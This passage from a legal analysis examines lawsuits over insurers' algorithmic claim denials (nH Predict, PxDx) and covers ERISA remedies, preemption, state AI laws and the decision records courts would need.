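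The vendor is hard to hold liable because it has no contract with the patient and can argue that the insurer's nurse made the decision. The lawsuits over nH Predict don't settle how far an independent vendor is liable. The patients suing UnitedHealth also sued naviHealth, but UnitedHealth owns naviHealth. The patients suing Humana describe naviHealth as Humana's contractor, but they sued only Humana. An insurer may be able to recover its losses from a vendor under their contract, but that money goes to the insurer rather than the patient.

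The closest ruling on vendors is from a hiring case. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sue the software company Workday for discrimination, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent when it screened applicants. If judges applied that reasoning to insurance, a vendor whose software effectively decides claims would be easier to sue than one whose software only retrieves documents.

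Malpractice law usually requires a doctor-patient relationship, which an insurer's reviewer doesn't have, but licensing boards can sometimes act. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over John Murphy, an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation. The ruling partly supports the argument that doctors answer for denials, but a board can't pay for the baker's therapy or discipline the manager who set the nurse's quota.

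### What the judges allowed

| | UnitedHealth, Minnesota, February 2025 | Humana, Kentucky, August 2025 | Cigna, California, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medicare Advantage | Medicare Advantage | Employer plans |
| Claims that may proceed | Breach of contract; breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract | The same two, plus unjust enrichment and fraud | Breach of fiduciary duty, for three of six patients; unfair competition, for two |
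| Claims dismissed | Five | Four, three of which the patients had conceded | Wrongful denial of benefits, with permission to try again |
| Duty to finish appeals first | Applied to every claim, but waived | Applied to at least one claim, but waived for all | Not at issue |

Medicare patients normally have to complete every level of appeal before they can sue. None of the patients suing UnitedHealth had done so. Judge John Tunheim excused them for two reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Some had allegedly been injured or died after losing care, which a later payment couldn't undo. The patients also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the final level. If that is true, hardly anyone could complete every level.

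The patients suing Humana made similar allegations. One of them, Sharon Merkley, says Humana refused to cover the same care seven times in a month, issuing each new refusal after she had won an appeal. She alleges five more refusals after a later hospital stay. Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings waived the requirement in this case too, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). Without these waivers, an insurer could keep its methods out of court by paying the most persistent patients. But both waivers rest on allegations, so the insurers may be able to reopen the issue if the evidence disproves those allegations.

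Most of the dismissed claims failed because the Medicare Act preempts, or displaces, state rules on subjects covered by Medicare's own standards for these plans. Deciding whether UnitedHealth had acted reasonably would have meant judging how it makes coverage decisions, which Medicare already regulates. Tunheim therefore dismissed the bad-faith claim and three claims under state statutes. Those statutes essentially required insurers to evaluate each claim promptly, individually and by reasonable standards, much as the newer state AI laws do. His reasoning suggests that the AI laws would not help Medicare Advantage members either.

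The contract claims survived because they depend on UnitedHealth's own documents, in which the company told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. A court doesn't need to apply Medicare's standards to compare that promise with what the company did. Tunheim recorded that UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. The company presumably meant that it didn't use the tool to decide coverage, since a statement quoted by Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need.

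An insurer's own promise is a precarious basis for holding it to account. The patients can sue because UnitedHealth promised that people would decide, although Medicare's rules would require it to consider each patient individually even without that promise. An insurer might avoid the next lawsuit by writing that software assists its staff, as far as Medicare's rules on such documents allow. The promise in Humana's case may already be too vague. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) refers to an alleged promise to work with members' doctors to help them "get the most appropriate care", which doesn't specify who decides or how.

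Jennings thought the patients were mainly seeking the return of premiums, because they had paid for individual review and allegedly didn't get it. If a court valued that review at $5 a month, an insurer with a million members would owe them $60 million for a year. That is enough to concern an insurer, but a woman who spent $12,000 of her own money on a nursing home would receive $60. Even the $5 would be hard to prove, because many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond Medicare's own.

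The fraud claim against Humana may be the most vulnerable, because it concerns what the company failed to tell people before they enrolled. Hilton reports in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* that the federal appeals court for the western states rejected California-law claims over UnitedHealth's marketing of Medicare Advantage because federal law preempted them. That case didn't involve AI and doesn't bind a judge in Kentucky, but Humana can cite it.

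### A doctor who only pushes the button

The Cigna case comes closest to deciding whether a signature is enough. The patients say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, but that PxDx, Cigna's matching list, decided instead. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because its doctors made the decisions using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that a plan that promises a medical director's decision doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached this conclusion even though he assumed he had to defer to Cigna's interpretation unless it was unreasonable. He also found that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, as the patients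 allege, can't be overseeing the algorithm.

Cigna (2025) denies that it broke the law and that PxDx is an algorithm. The second denial may not help Cigna much, because if a plan promises that a doctor will make the decision, using a simple list instead breaks that promise just as much as using an algorithm.

The patients' claim for benefits failed because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their tests. The case went forward on the other two claims, according to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). Those claims could lead to an order requiring Cigna to change its practice, but it remains unclear whether they could also require Cigna to return money.

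### Why federal law pays workers so little

ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, gives workers some useful procedural rights. Under the Labor Department's rules, a "full and fair" review must be done by someone other than the first reviewer or that person's subordinate, and the new reviewer must give no weight to the first decision. If the case turns on medical judgement, the new reviewer must consult a suitably trained health professional. The worker can ask for free copies of everything relevant to her claim, including material produced while deciding it, even if the reviewer didn't rely on it. This seems to cover a model's score or summary.

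If a patient sues over an insurance denial, a judge will often overturn it only if it was unreasonable, not just wrong, because many plans give the administrator discretion to interpret their terms.

The baker's remedies are narrower still. She can recover the benefit she was owed and perhaps her legal fees, but not lost wages, compensation for pain or punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 1987 and again in 2004 that workers can't avoid these limits by suing over the refusal under state law. If she pays $1,500 for the 12 sessions herself, she can try to recover that amount. If she can't afford them and never regains full use of her shoulder, she may recover nothing, because she has no bill to submit.

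This undermines the argument that liability will make companies careful. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 workers $1,500 each, and ten of them sue and win the $1,500 plus $5,000 each in legal fees. The insurer pays $65,000 and is still $85,000 better off. The insurer owes no more even if a denial causes a lifelong disability.

In a self-funded plan, the employer pays claims from its own money and hires an administrator, often a large insurer, to decide them. ERISA generally preempts state laws that affect employer plans but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. Drozd applied that exception to California's requirement that a licensed professional decide questions of medical necessity. But ERISA bars states from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the exception doesn't help workers in those plans. They make up about two-thirds of workers with employer coverage,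 according to KFF's surveys of employers.

Two bakers in Spokane with cards from the same insurer could therefore have different rights. Washington's limits on AI denials apply to a baker at a small shop that buys insurance, but generally not to one at a supermarket chain that funds its own plan.

The Labor Department can sue on behalf of workers in both kinds of plan. In 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers self-funded plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied all claims for urine drug tests for about three years without deciding whether each test was medically necessary, and had denied emergency-room claims based on diagnosis codes. This appears to be the settled case on bulk denials that KFF describes. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

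A government lawsuit of this kind avoids several problems that patients face. The department doesn't have to wait for individual workers to appeal, and it doesn't need a judge's permission to sue on behalf of a group. It also didn't have to argue about whether UMR's system was AI, since the alleged violation was the lack of individual review. But the department can investigate only a few of the many companies that administer plans.

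### The campaign to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law. In this one, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked for draft legislation. The draft was to spare certain state laws, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI, but the order did not list health insurance among them.

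In March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protections in place. The recommendations have no legal force, so insurers must still follow the state AI laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

A broad federal law overriding state AI laws might still leave state rules on insurance denials in place. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protects state insurance laws from federal statutes that don't specifically relate to insurance, so states could argue that their rules survive if the new law didn't mention insurance. Congress could prevent that argument by adding a sentence saying that the law applies to insurance.

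None of the surviving claims against the three insurers depends on an AI law. The claims against UnitedHealth and Humana rest on contracts and older principles such as fraud. The unfair competition claim against Cigna relies on a California provision that requires a licensed professional to make medical-necessity denials and doesn't mention software. Patients in insured plans would lose more if the requirements that only AI laws impose were removed, such as Washington's requirement for yearly figures on denials that involved AI. Self-funded plans and Medicare Advantage are already largely outside the state laws.

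### Drugs and jobs

A patient harmed by a formulary choice usually has to challenge the refusal of her own exception request, because courts often treat a plan's coverage choices as plan design rather than decisions she can sue over. If software omitted a trial from the evidence review, she may never find out.

A laid-off worker can sue under discrimination law if the ranking put people of her age, sex or race at a disadvantage, and the Workday case suggests she might be able to sue the vendor too. If the ranking was wrong but not discriminatory, most US workers have no claim. California's SB 947 leaves enforcement to officials.

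### Records that can reconstruct a decision

Judge Drozd dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the patients suing Cigna but allowed them to amend those claims. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and that the company had no such letters for these three. The patients believed Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence of this, so Drozd accepted the company's account.

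A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, did receive a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. He says he didn't learn what Cigna was doing until he read ProPublica's article in 2023. Drozd ruled that two of his three claims were too late, partly because he couldn't be given extra time after receiving the letter. His claim for breach of fiduciary duty survived because a mention in a letter doesn't prove that he actually knew what Cigna was doing. A notice should therefore explain in plain language what the software did, since a product name can hurt a patient's case without informing the patient.

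To reconstruct the baker's denial, a court would need most of these records:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Her file as the insurer received it, with dates | The note about her nerve injury arrived before the refusal |
| The software's summary and the pages it used | The software left the note out |
| The model's version and settings on that day | Whether a later test used the same software |
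| The coverage rule in force | Whether the 20-session figure came from her policy or from an average of other patients |
| The score or recommendation | The nurse saw "deny" before she decided |
| What the nurse opened, for how long, and what she changed | She read only the summary |
| Targets for staff and instructions to the software | Whether someone wanted fewer approvals |
| The notice to the patient | Whether the stated reason matches the actual one |

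The document dispute in the UnitedHealth case shows which of these records patients may be able to get. The company wanted to begin with evidence about the named patients alone. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the Minnesota court's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), because evidence about how the company treated all members is also relevant to how it treated the named patients. Those patients still need the court's permission to represent other members.

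In the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Elkins required UnitedHealth to disclose its policies and training materials on nursing-home claims since January 2017, documents about how nH Predict works and what the company hoped to gain from it, and projected savings from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on nursing-home care. These personnel records should help establish whether the company punished staff who departed from the tool's forecasts.

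She did not require UnitedHealth to produce the model's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because she wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to whether the company had broken a promise about who decides. That makes sense for the contract claims. But the patients may be able to prove that staff followed the forecasts without being able to test whether the forecasts were any good. Someone suing a vendor over faulty software would need the material she excluded.

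She also refused the request for policies on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. UnitedHealth had supplied a sworn statement that it didn't use nH Predict there, and the patients had no evidence to contradict it. As with Cigna's letters, only the company knew what its systems had done.

Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth had 21 days to produce the documents. UnitedHealth later asked for more time, and the patients didn't object, according to the court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent a wider group, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. That is four years after they sued and nearly 11 years after the earliest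 policies they requested.

Companies would therefore have to keep decision records for much longer than some laws require. The EU's AI Act requires employers to keep logs for at least six months, which would be too short in a case like this. A worker has up to six years to sue over a breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, or three years after she learns of it if that comes sooner, so six years is a more sensible minimum. The company would also have to keep the old version of the model, or at least its outputs, because it couldn't use an updated model to show what the nurse saw.

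A legislature could give insurers a strong reason to keep records of their reviews by presuming that nobody reviewed a denial if the insurer can't produce the record. Insurers that review cases carefully would have little to fear. If UnitedHealth's medical directors decide without relying on nH Predict, as the company says, it could show this most quickly with a log of which records they opened and for how long.
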